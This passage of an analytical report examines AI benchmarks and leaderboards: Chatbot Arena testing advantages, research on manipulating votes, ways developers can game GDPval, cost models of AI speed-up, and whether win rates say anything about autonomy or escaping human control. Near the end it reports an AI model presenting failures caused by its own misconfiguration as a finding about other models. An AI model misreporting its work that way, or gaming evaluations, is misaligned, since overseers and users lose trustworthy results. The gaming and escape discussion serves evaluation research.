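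Private variants widen the gap because each one collects its own prompts. The site had also stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. It had retired 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of the others.

Earlier prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of arena data. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

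| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the multiple-choice score fell slightly. Arena replied that the gain was on ArenaHard, which uses fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, and not on the arena itself. Arena is right that the 112% should not be quoted as an arena result. The experiment is still good evidence that training on arena prompts improves performance on similar prompts. It is weaker evidence that the model did not improve more broadly, because a multiple-choice test would probably miss an improvement in open-ended answers.

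Arena also objected that open models received 40.9% of the data, not about 9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding those with downloadable weights brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena did not deny showing some models more often. It said that it favours the best models to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

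A model that improves sharply on arena prompts but not on fresh prompts of the same kind has probably overfitted to the arena. Showing models equally often would narrow the gap in developers' access to prompts. Giving every developer the same prompts would narrow it further, but would also let everyone train for the test.

### What has changed in the rules

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has fully adopted one and moved towards another:

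| Recommendation | Rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private test result permanently | Results go privately to the provider, which can also withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed number, only the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Show models at fairer rates | Public models typically have equal chances, with exceptions |
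| List all retired models | A public list, which began in June 2025 |

Arena also promised in its reply that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The current rule is broader but vaguer. Arena marks the score of any model that a company tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has "enough" new votes. This addresses the statistical problem if Arena requires several times as many new votes as old ones or drops the old votes, but the published text doesn't specify either.

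LMArena still doesn't publish the number of tests behind each score. In 2025, its *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. A note such as "best of 12 tested variants" would let readers estimate the effect of luck without revealing anything about the unreleased models.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. Under the current rules, LMArena promises to share only portions of the data. Companies that test unreleased models still receive conversation data to help improve them, so frequent testers keep an advantage.

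### False votes

Anyone can vote on an open arena, so a company or its fans could try to vote for a favourite model. The arena hides the models' names, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. The researchers worked with the arena's developers on defences. The arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more tests to keep out bots. They concluded that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive.

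Close rankings can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two moved the second-placed version of GPT-4 into first. In both votes, it had lost to a model ranked below 40th. On MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change first place.

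The researchers looked for the most influential votes after the fact, and the two leading models were almost level, so the result doesn't show that two false votes can put any model first. It is mainly a warning against treating a near-tie as a ranking. Sports rankings can be similarly fragile, as removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team.

Huang, Shen and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which a few hundred false votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 votes. Moving a model up two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. With up to 10,000, some models rose 15 to 20 places. Models just below a tight cluster of rivals were the easiest to move, because a small increase in rating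 carried them past several others.

For ethical reasons, the team did not try manipulating votes on a live site. It found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. If the same proportion held for the 9.2 million votes on Arena's main text leaderboard, an attack that took 2,000 manipulated votes in the study would take about 185,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code or search, are easier targets.

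A typical sign of manipulation is a group of accounts whose votes almost always help the same model. Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified accounts, limits on viewing many comparisons without voting, and equal weight for different groups of prompts, so that many prompts of one kind cannot dominate. They also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. When they simulated adding extra models to lift a favoured one, the formula cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly. No single formula is likely to replace checks on who is voting, but a site that requires a verified login will attract fewer and less varied voters.

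### Gaming comparisons of professional work

False votes are less of a concern in GDPval and GDPval-AA, where the evaluator chooses the judges, but other kinds of gaming become easier. For example, developers can train directly on the 220 GDPval tasks that are public. Some of that training is useful, because a model that learns to draw clear stage plots will draw better ones for any band, but learning only where the drummer in one task needs a monitor won't help it with other jobs.

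OpenAI could test for this with the 1,100 GDPval tasks it has not released. Suppose a model wins 85% of comparisons on the open tasks but 75% on 220 unreleased tasks of similar difficulty. Even if each task counted as only one independent verdict, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so a 10-point gap would be good evidence that the model had an advantage on the open tasks.

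A developer can also tune a model to a judge. While Gemini 3 Pro was GDPval-AA's only judge, a developer could have run the public tasks, had Gemini compare the deliverables and trained a model on the winners, though this doesn't show that anyone did. A model trained this way might learn to give a sales forecast headings that help it win with Gemini but don't impress a sales director. A sign of this tuning would be a win rate that rises with the usual judge but not with human experts or an AI judge that wasn't used in training.

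Submitting the best of several drafts is harder to assess, because professionals also write several drafts and hand over the best. Suppose an AI system's work has a 50% chance of beating the professional's, and each attempt is independent. If the developer makes four attempts, shows them all to the judge and submits a winner whenever there is one, the win rate rises to 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). If the system picks a draft at random, the win rate stays at 50%. A system that checks its own drafts will usually score between 50% and 94%, depending on how well it recognises good work.

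Submitting the best of several drafts is legitimate if the product does the same for its customers and chooses without seeing the judge's verdicts or the professional's deliverable. The developer should also state the number of drafts and their cost, because a system that makes four attempts may cost about four times as much to run. OpenAI's experiment in which GPT-5 chose the best of four attempts was legitimate in this sense, since the researchers disclosed it. The practice becomes misleading when a developer picks the winning draft by hand or with the benchmark's own judge, because neither method is available to a customer with a new task.

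### What each safeguard costs in openness

Private tasks, rotating judges and fixed entry rules each make gaming harder, but they affect outsiders' ability to check the results in different ways:

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Training on the test | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the comparison |
| Rotating judges | Tuning to one judge | Scores from different periods are harder to compare, and secret judges prevent replication |
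| Fixed entry rules | Choosing the best of many variants or drafts | Little for readers, though developers lose some secrecy |

Keeping tasks private has the most serious drawback, because faults in them could go unnoticed for years. Readers found dead links and outdated questions in GDPval because its tasks were public. Private tasks also don't stay fully private, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the tasks there. An evaluator can reduce the risk of unnoticed faults by publishing a few examples from the start and the remaining tasks once they are no longer in use.

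Rotating judges has fewer drawbacks if the evaluator publishes the full list of possible judges and keeps secret only which one will grade each comparison. Some evidence suggests that using several judges also reduces the gain from selection. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, on Chatbot Arena data, a design informed by a study of the sources of error reduced the potential range of gaming by about 43%. Such a design might average verdicts over several judges and wordings of the instructions. GDPval-AA loses much of that benefit because it randomly picks one judge per comparison.

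Fixed entry rules are the easiest safeguard to adopt and should come first. An evaluator can require one named version of each model, set the number of attempts in advance and publish every result. These rules increase openness, but they work only if the evaluator runs the models, as Artificial Analysis does for GDPval-AA. If a developer runs the test itself and reports a win rate, outsiders cannot check how many attempts it made.

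## Working out whether winning work is worth using

An employer can't work out from a win rate alone, even an honestly measured one, how much time an AI system would save. Someone has to check the system's work and redo the task when that work isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues account for both in a small cost model published with GDPval.

### Adding up the hours

The cost model describes a professional who hands a task to an AI model, reviews the deliverable and, if it falls short, does the whole task personally. The expected time per task is

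T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the AI model's working time, R is the time for the review, H is the time the professional needs for the task, and w is the AI model's win rate. On GDPval's 220 open tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%, so

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Dividing 404 by 360 gives the speed-up of 1.12 in the GDPval paper. If w rises to 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro's win-or-tie rate, and nothing else changes, the expected time falls to about 219 minutes and the speed-up rises to 1.85.

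| Win rate used | w | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, with GPT-5's working time | 74% | 219 minutes | 1.85 |
| GPT-5.5, with GPT-5's working time | 84.9% | 175 minutes | 2.32 |
| A model that never loses, with GPT-5's working time | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.56 |

The paper also lists GPT-5 as 90 times faster than the professionals, which is 404 minutes divided by 4.5. OpenAI rounded this to "roughly 100x faster" in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), but warned that the figure leaves out human oversight and revision, so it describes a deliverable that nobody reads before using it.

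With review included, the AI model's own speed hardly matters. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the speed-up would have been 1.14 instead of 1.12. A model saves time only if w is above 28% (113.5 divided by 404), so GPT-4o would have slowed the professionals down. Even a flawless model can't give a speed-up above 3.56 as long as each review takes 109 minutes. If w is 74%, halving the review time would help about as much as halving the number of losses.

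### What the averages leave out

The calculation uses the average task, but GDPval's tasks vary greatly in length, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. The tasks that models lose therefore take longer than average to redo. In an invented example, an office has equal numbers of two-hour tasks, on which the model wins 58% of the time, and tasks of about eleven and a half hours, on which it wins 20%. The average task time and average w are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expected time rises to about 414 minutes, so using the model no longer saves time.

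Another omission makes the AI model look worse than it should. A manager often reviews a professional's work too, and the formula leaves out that time. If every human deliverable also needed a 109-minute review, GPT-5's speed-up would be 1.20, and a w of 74% would give 2.08. The length of the tasks is also uncertain. The paper gives 404 minutes here but 9.49 hours in its summary of the same 220 tasks, and doesn't explain the difference. With the longer time and no added human review, the two speed-ups would be 1.24 and 2.18.

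Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the speed-up if the professional keeps asking the model for new attempts. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39, while GPT-4o's falls to 0.46 because the professional spends so long reviewing bad work. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The team thinks this assumption understates the speed-up, since a professional would improve the request after each failure and review faster with practice. But it overstates the speed-up on tasks that the model can't do at all, where every further attempt adds another review.

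None of these versions includes the time needed to write the request. GDPval's requests are detailed, and writing one from scratch may use up much of the saving on a short task.

### Does w count ties?

Patwardhan and colleagues define w to exclude ties, but the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 in their cost model probably includes them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* gives GPT-5 almost the same rate, 38.8%, for wins and ties together. If the 39.0% covered only wins, GPT-5 would have tied in almost none of its comparisons, whereas GPT-5.2 tied in about a fifth.

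This formula should count ties along with wins, because a professional has no reason to redo work that is already as good as their own. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright, and counting only those wins would lower its speed-up from 1.85 to 1.47.

### Can a reviewer tell a win from a loss?

The formula also assumes that the reviewer accepts every deliverable that would have won or tied and rejects every one that would have lost. GDPval's judges had the professional's version next to the AI system's, so an accountant could notice that a travel expense in one budget was missing from the other. A reviewer in an office has only the AI system's budget. Reading one document might be quicker, but the missing expense is harder to spot.

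Even with both versions in front of them, GDPval's experts may err on about 17.6% of comparisons, the rate that their 71% agreement implies if their errors are independent. A reviewer with the same error rate would redo some good work and let some bad work through:

| | GPT-5 (w = 39%) | w = 74% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up with a perfect reviewer | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| Speed-up with a reviewer who errs 17.6% of the time | 1.17 | 1.60 |
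| Share of tasks where inferior work gets through | 10.7% | 4.6% |

GPT-5's speed-up rises when the reviewer accepts bad work, because the formula counts every accepted deliverable as a success. Approving everything would give the maximum speed-up of 3.56. Measuring speed alone would therefore reward careless checking, so a firm that tries this should also count the errors that clients find later.

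### How bad the losses are

The experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses for Patwardhan and colleagues also rated how bad each deliverable was. "Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. "Bad" meant unfit for use but not dangerous.

| Second expert's rating | Share of GPT-5's losses | Share of all GPT-5's deliverables |
|---|---|---|
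| Better than the professional's | 23% | 14% |
| Acceptable but subpar | about 48% | 29% |
| Bad | about 26% | 16% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% | 2% |

The paper gives 23% for the first row, roughly 3% for the last, and roughly 29% for the last two together. The other two shares follow by subtraction. The right-hand column uses an assumed loss rate of 61%, which means about 18% of GPT-5's output was unfit for use, including nearly 2% that was catastrophic.

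Most of the losing work was therefore usable. If the professional redid only the unfit 18%, GPT-5's speed-up would be 2.17 instead of 1.12. If each subpar deliverable also took an hour to repair, the speed-up would still be almost 2. Lowering the standard from "as good as mine" to "good enough" raises GPT-5's speed-up by more than switching to a model with a w of 74% would under the stricter standard. Whether the lower standard is sensible depends on the task. A subpar shift rota may be fine, but a law firm that sends out subpar contracts will lose clients.

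The rare catastrophes matter more than their share suggests, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost model leaves them out. GPT-5 reduces the average cost of a task from $361 to about $307, a saving of $54. If 1.8% of deliverables are catastrophic and the reviewer catches none of them, an average cost of about $3,000 per catastrophe cancels the saving. If the reviewer catches nine in ten, that threshold rises to about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than $30,000, though an insulting reply to a customer usually costs less.

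Winning work isn't necessarily safe either. A nurse comparing two care plans may rightly prefer the AI system's because it is clearer and more complete, even though both contain the same dangerous dose. The experts rated the severity only of GPT-5's losses, so its true share of catastrophic work could be above 2%. But 23% of the ratings contradicted the original verdict, so some of the "catastrophic" labels may be disputable. The published breakdown has no matching ratings for the professionals' deliverables, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 made dangerous mistakes more often than they did.

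These ratings describe a model from 2025. If the mix of failures had stayed the same, GPT-5.5, which lost 15.1% of its comparisons, would have produced unfit work on about 4% of tasks and catastrophic work on about 0.5%. But the mix may well have changed, because formatting faults are easier to train away than confident errors of judgment. Serious failures could therefore make up a larger share of a smaller number of losses.

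### Better than the reference, or good enough to accept

Some evaluators ask directly whether work meets an acceptable standard. In software, the natural test is whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, meaning add it to its official code. Lu, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark around that question for the coding company Cognition, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each task gives an AI system a real open-source project and one issue to fix. Hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers check whether the fix works, breaks nothing else and follows the project's conventions.

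Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) sets a stricter standard. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, using projects they maintain. Some criteria are "blocking", and a change that fails any of them scores zero however good the rest is. Other criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, the change should fix both. A judge comparing two changes side by side could easily choose the neater one without noticing that neither fixes the second bug.

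At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. These scores are not merge rates, because a change that passes all the blocking criteria can still lose points on others. At least 45.5% of Claude's changes must therefore have passed the blocking criteria, and probably more did. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, but the gap between that and Claude's 45.5% doesn't measure the difference between the two standards, because the tasks and models are different.

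In 80% of FrontierCode's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the original project merged. Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle faults in solutions taken from the original projects, and in one case a security vulnerability. An AI system could therefore beat the merged human change and still fail FrontierCode, or write a change that is worse than the human's but still fit to merge. GDPval, by contrast, measures success against the professional's deliverable, even if that deliverable has faults.

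Acceptance standards have their own weakness, because somebody has to decide where to set them. Scores fell sharply when Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, raised the standard and chose larger tasks for a new version of its benchmark. Grok 4.7 had scored 47.6% on the previous version. A score of zero can also exaggerate a fault that the author could fix in two minutes if a maintainer asked.

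GDPval's evaluators could collect both kinds of evidence with little extra work, because they already study both deliverables to choose the better one. They could then rate each as ready to send, in need of minor repairs or unusable. These ratings would also give an acceptance rate for professionals, which an employer needs to decide whether an 80% acceptance rate for AI is poor or normal.

### Attaching dollars to wins

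Zeinali and colleagues, who measured how much value AI systems produce per unit of energy, convert wins directly into money. They multiply the time an expert took by the median wage in the occupation. They credit the AI system with the full amount if an AI judge decides that its deliverable wins or ties, and with nothing if it loses. They calculate that the model GLM 5.2 produced $74.19 of value per task, or $72.27 after the cost of running it.

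This method is close to GDPval's cost model. With M, R and H now in dollars, the expected saving in the cost model is

H − (M + R + (1 − w)H) = wH − M − R

Zeinali and colleagues calculate net value as essentially wH − M, which omits only the cost of review. If each deliverable also needed GDPval's average review, at $86, their net value of $72.27 per task would become a loss of about $14. This comparison is rough because they weight occupations by share of the economy, while the $86 is a plain average. Still, an employer can't treat the $72.27 as money saved unless the work needs almost no checking.

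Zeinali and colleagues describe giving no credit for a loss as conservative. That is true for the many losses that are usable, but a catastrophic loss can do far more harm than the task was worth, so giving it zero is generous. Full credit for a tie is reasonable if the expert's own deliverable was good enough to use.

Dollar totals are also less precise than win rates, because a few expensive tasks dominate them. GDPval estimates that the median open task is worth $175 and the most expensive $4,114, so one verdict on the most expensive task counts as much as 23 verdicts on median tasks. Weighting the 220 tasks by value gives about as much precision as 67 equally valuable tasks would, so the margin of error is almost twice as wide.

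Labour cost is a poor measure of value, because a guide that nobody opens costs as much to write as one that saves a team an hour every week. wH estimates the labour cost of the tasks on which the AI system matched an expert, and this estimate depends on how the expert would otherwise have worked. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI, it won or tied about half as often as it did against experts working without AI, and the experts took about 23% less time. Its net value per unit of energy fell by 70%. The comparison with experts who used AI is the relevant one for an office whose staff already use it.

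### Do higher scores lead to more use?

If models with higher win rates are more useful, people should turn to a new model most in the kinds of work where its win rate has improved most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tests this with business customers of ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that the share of requests going to the most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments.

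A correlation of 0.34 would mean that GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation between departments, but the estimate is imprecise because it covers only 19 departments. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69. If there were no link, a sample this small would still produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.34 about 15% of the time. With about 34 departments, the same correlation would be statistically significant by the usual test. GDPval also has at most 30 tasks per occupation, so the measured gains are noisy, and this kind of noise usually makes a real link look weaker.

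The customers all buy from one vendor, so a department that switched from OpenAI to Anthropic would look like one that had lost interest in AI. Higher usage could also have led to better benchmark results, if OpenAI concentrated its training on the kinds of work for which customers were already using its models more. The data also count requests rather than finished tasks, so an employee who asks three times because the first two answers were poor adds three requests. OpenAI concludes only that benchmarks may help forecast usage but miss other factors that influence it, which is still a little stronger than data from 19 departments can support.

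EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point rise in a model's intelligence score now goes with 20% more traffic from developers, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. The link may have weakened because more models are now good enough for most requests, so developers choose by price or speed.

Evidence of benefit is harder to find than evidence of use. In its GPT-5.2 launch post, OpenAI wrote that the average ChatGPT Enterprise user reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, which is 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. Workers may misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI, but their estimates are far below a 90-fold speed-up. Fortune (2026) reported in August that earlier OpenAI research had found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. OpenAI employed three of that study's five authors and paid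 the other two, but the result runs against the company's commercial interest. Revenue per employee can miss some benefits, since a firm can use the saved hours to improve its work or shorten its days without selling more.

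## Deciding what a win rate says about autonomy

An employer may see GPT-5.5's 84.9% against professionals as a reason to buy, while someone worried about safety may see it as a warning. If an AI system does experts' work as well as the experts do, perhaps it can also act on its own, and a system that can act on its own might escape human control. The argument turns on autonomy, which is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without a person specifying, checking or correcting the work. GDPval doesn't measure autonomy directly, so the argument needs three premises to get there from a win rate:

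| Premise | What GDPval measures |
|---|---|
| The tasks resemble whole jobs | Single assignments with complete instructions |
| Quality on one task carries over to long chains of tasks | Separate tasks, each with its own materials from a professional |
| A good deliverable reveals the conduct behind it | The finished files, without the actions that produced them |

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the system can work alone. To escape human control, it would also need access to the right computers, a way past the people trying to stop it, and a goal that leads it to try. Nobody in a GDPval task tries to stop the AI system, so its score can't show how it would cope with resistance.

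### Are the tasks like whole jobs?

A job consists of many tasks, and part of the work is deciding which to do next. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick makes this point about GDPval in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. His own job includes teaching, research, writing and filling out annual reports. An AI system could write a better annual report than he does and still be unable to determine that he should spend the afternoon helping a struggling student instead.

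Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each GDPval request contains the full context and the AI system gets one attempt, whereas real workers often have to find out what the task is. A concierge can ask the manager who the guide is for, show a draft and revise it after feedback. Brand and Burnham note that the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents also use a single fixed request with no back-and-forth.

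To test how much the full context matters, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. They left out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work, which was worse than with the full requests because the model struggled to work out the missing context.

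The drop reflects missing information as well as the ability to cope with vague instructions. If a golf club wants its logo on every page of a guide but the short request omits this, an AI system could meet the requirement only by luck, and so could a second concierge who had never worked at the club. An evaluator could separate the two effects by giving another professional the same short request and letting both the professional and the AI system ask questions. The experiment also covers only GPT-5, on an earlier version of the open tasks, so newer models may show a smaller drop.

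Task length also matters, since GDPval win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. Half of the open tasks take five hours or less, a quarter take ten hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours. The decline is therefore based on rather few long tasks. The longest quarter contains about 55 tasks, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error between 4 and 13 points, depending on how closely the nine verdicts on each task agree.

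Because GDPval leaves out some tasks, its win rate can't establish that an AI system can do a whole job, but the omissions are not evidence that it can't. Other tests cover some of the excluded work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and describes the model updating customer records and organising calendars.

### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

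Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index compares AI work with a professional's, but its results are very different. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a measure of how much remote work AI can automate. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240. Three reviewers decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept an AI system's deliverable as at least as good as the freelancer's. The resulting "automation rate" corresponds to GDPval's win-or-tie rate.

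In February 2026, the top scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index and 74% on GDPval, held by different models. GPT-5.5 later scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index and 84.9% on GDPval, an even wider gap.

The type of work probably explains most of this gap. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards projects that a reviewer can judge by looking or listening, such as 3D models, animations and music, and AI systems have been weaker at these than at text. In 45.6% of failures, the work was poor, often at the level of an amateur or a child. The early successes included some audio and image tasks, as well as report writing and data retrieval, which are similar to GDPval tasks.

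Task length explains less than the averages of 29 and 7 hours suggest. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on freelance projects were flat or rose slightly with the time a person had needed. They should have fallen sharply if length were the main obstacle. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. GPT-5.5 succeeded on only about 15 of the 240 projects, so chance variation could still hide a modest effect of length. GDPval's longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than length, such as the kind of file they require.

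Poor tools were not the main cause of the low scores. Brand and Burnham found that the original tests gave AI systems one hour per project and little of the relevant software. When the testers extended the time limit and installed more software, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

By July 2026 the systems had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts. The best scores rose quickly:

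| Model | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 of 240 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 of 240 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 of 240 |

Some of the rise comes from the better setup. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project because its output costs more, while the other two models in the July test had $50. With 240 projects, the margin of error on its score is nearly 5 points, but Fable 5 is still clearly ahead of the models from early 2026. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no scores for the GPT-6 models or Fable 5.2, which would probably do better.

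The reviewers' reported agreement of 94.4% is little evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two reviewers who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The low scores are still believable because many of the failures were obvious. More than a third of failed projects were incomplete, with truncated videos or missing files.

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that an AI system could run a freelance business. The test excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, and the system receives every file it needs. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree with them on what they want, and adapt when they change their minds.

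### Messier tasks and harder ones

APEX-Agents, where the AI system has to find the relevant documents itself, shows that short assignments can be difficult too. Its tasks take experts about two hours on average, yet the top score in February 2026 was 30%. That score can't be compared directly with GDPval's 74%, because its developers used AI models to make the tasks harder and an answer only has to meet a rubric, not beat a professional's work.

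*WorkWorlds* (2026), which presents a benchmark built around a simulated company, notes that APEX-Agents tasks take place inside a project rather than a whole company. Every task draws on the same pool of documents, which have no dates and are equally accessible to all employees. A real analyst can open only some of the firm's files, and has to know which are out of date and which colleague has the rest.

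GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, goes further in difficulty than in realism. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval is inadequate for today's models because OpenAI designed it before AI agents were widely used. They chose 11 fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and cybersecurity, and worked with 14 specialist companies on 206 tasks. When GDPx launched in November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% by 26 November.

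The 12% score on GDPx doesn't measure the share of professional work AI can do, because the developers wanted tasks that leave plenty of room for future models to improve. They grade law and finance tasks pass or fail by default, so a nearly complete answer scores the same as a blank one, and almost every model scored exactly 0 on these tasks at launch. Some models also lose points because safety filters stop them from attempting tasks in biology, cybersecurity or AI alignment. A low score on GDPx and a high score on GDPval are therefore both weak evidence about whether a system could act alone.

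Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work is smaller but bears more directly on autonomy. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI systems do tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards for human staff. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The systems did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work requiring judgment. In November, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

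That standard is demanding, since editors send back many human drafts too. The task selection also makes the models look slightly worse than they are. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If an evaluator drops each task once AI systems can do it, the score on the remaining tasks will always look low, even while the systems take over more of the job.

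Brand and Burnham expected something like this pattern. They thought high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI can take over whole professions. They expected people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Evidence from late 2026 supports them, although it also shows AI systems taking over individual steps completely.

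### From one good deliverable to fifty in a row

Suppose a system has a 98% chance of avoiding a serious error at each step of a project. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without one is

P = 0.98ⁿ

For 50 steps, this is about 36%. Small differences in reliability become large ones over a long project:

| Chance of avoiding a serious error at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
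|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If a step is a whole GDPval task and a serious error is a catastrophic deliverable, the first row roughly describes GPT-5 in 2025. Nearly 2% of its deliverables may have been catastrophic. About 99.5% of GPT-5.5's deliverables would be free of catastrophic errors if its mix of failures were the same as GPT-5's. Fifty GDPval tasks would take a professional about 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. A win rate doesn't show which row applies, because a loss over a slightly worse font counts the same as a loss over a fraudulent recommendation.

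The calculation assumes nobody fixes errors, but a capable system checks its own work. If it catches and fixes half of its serious errors before they do damage, the error rate falls from 2% to 1% per step, and the chance of completing 50 steps without an uncorrected serious error rises to 61%. If it catches and fixes nine in ten, the chance is 90%.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents tend to overrate their own output, and that results improved when a separate AI critic opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back. Checking was less effective for GPT-5's GDPval slides, many of which still had serious formatting faults after the model had inspected them. A critic also can't fix something that it doesn't recognise as an error.

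Epoch's test includes an error of this kind. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who saw so many empty answers might have checked the settings first. In a longer project, the next step would have built on this false result, and the conclusion could have been wrong even if every later step was carried out perfectly.

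GDPval can't show errors building up in this way, because every task starts with materials from a professional. In a real project, the AI system's budget becomes the input for its sales forecast, and the forecast becomes the input for its hiring plan. After a first serious error, all the later work may have to be redone. This doesn't change the 36%, which depends only on whether a first serious error occurs.

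Errors can also share a cause. Suppose a system makes no serious errors on four projects out of five, but misunderstands the subject of the fifth and makes serious errors at 10% of steps. Its average reliability is still 98% per step. Its chance of completing a random 50-step project without a serious error is about 80%, because all the errors fall in a fifth of the projects. If every step had an independent 2% chance of a serious error, that figure would be 36%. An employer who learned to recognise the bad projects could safely delegate the rest.

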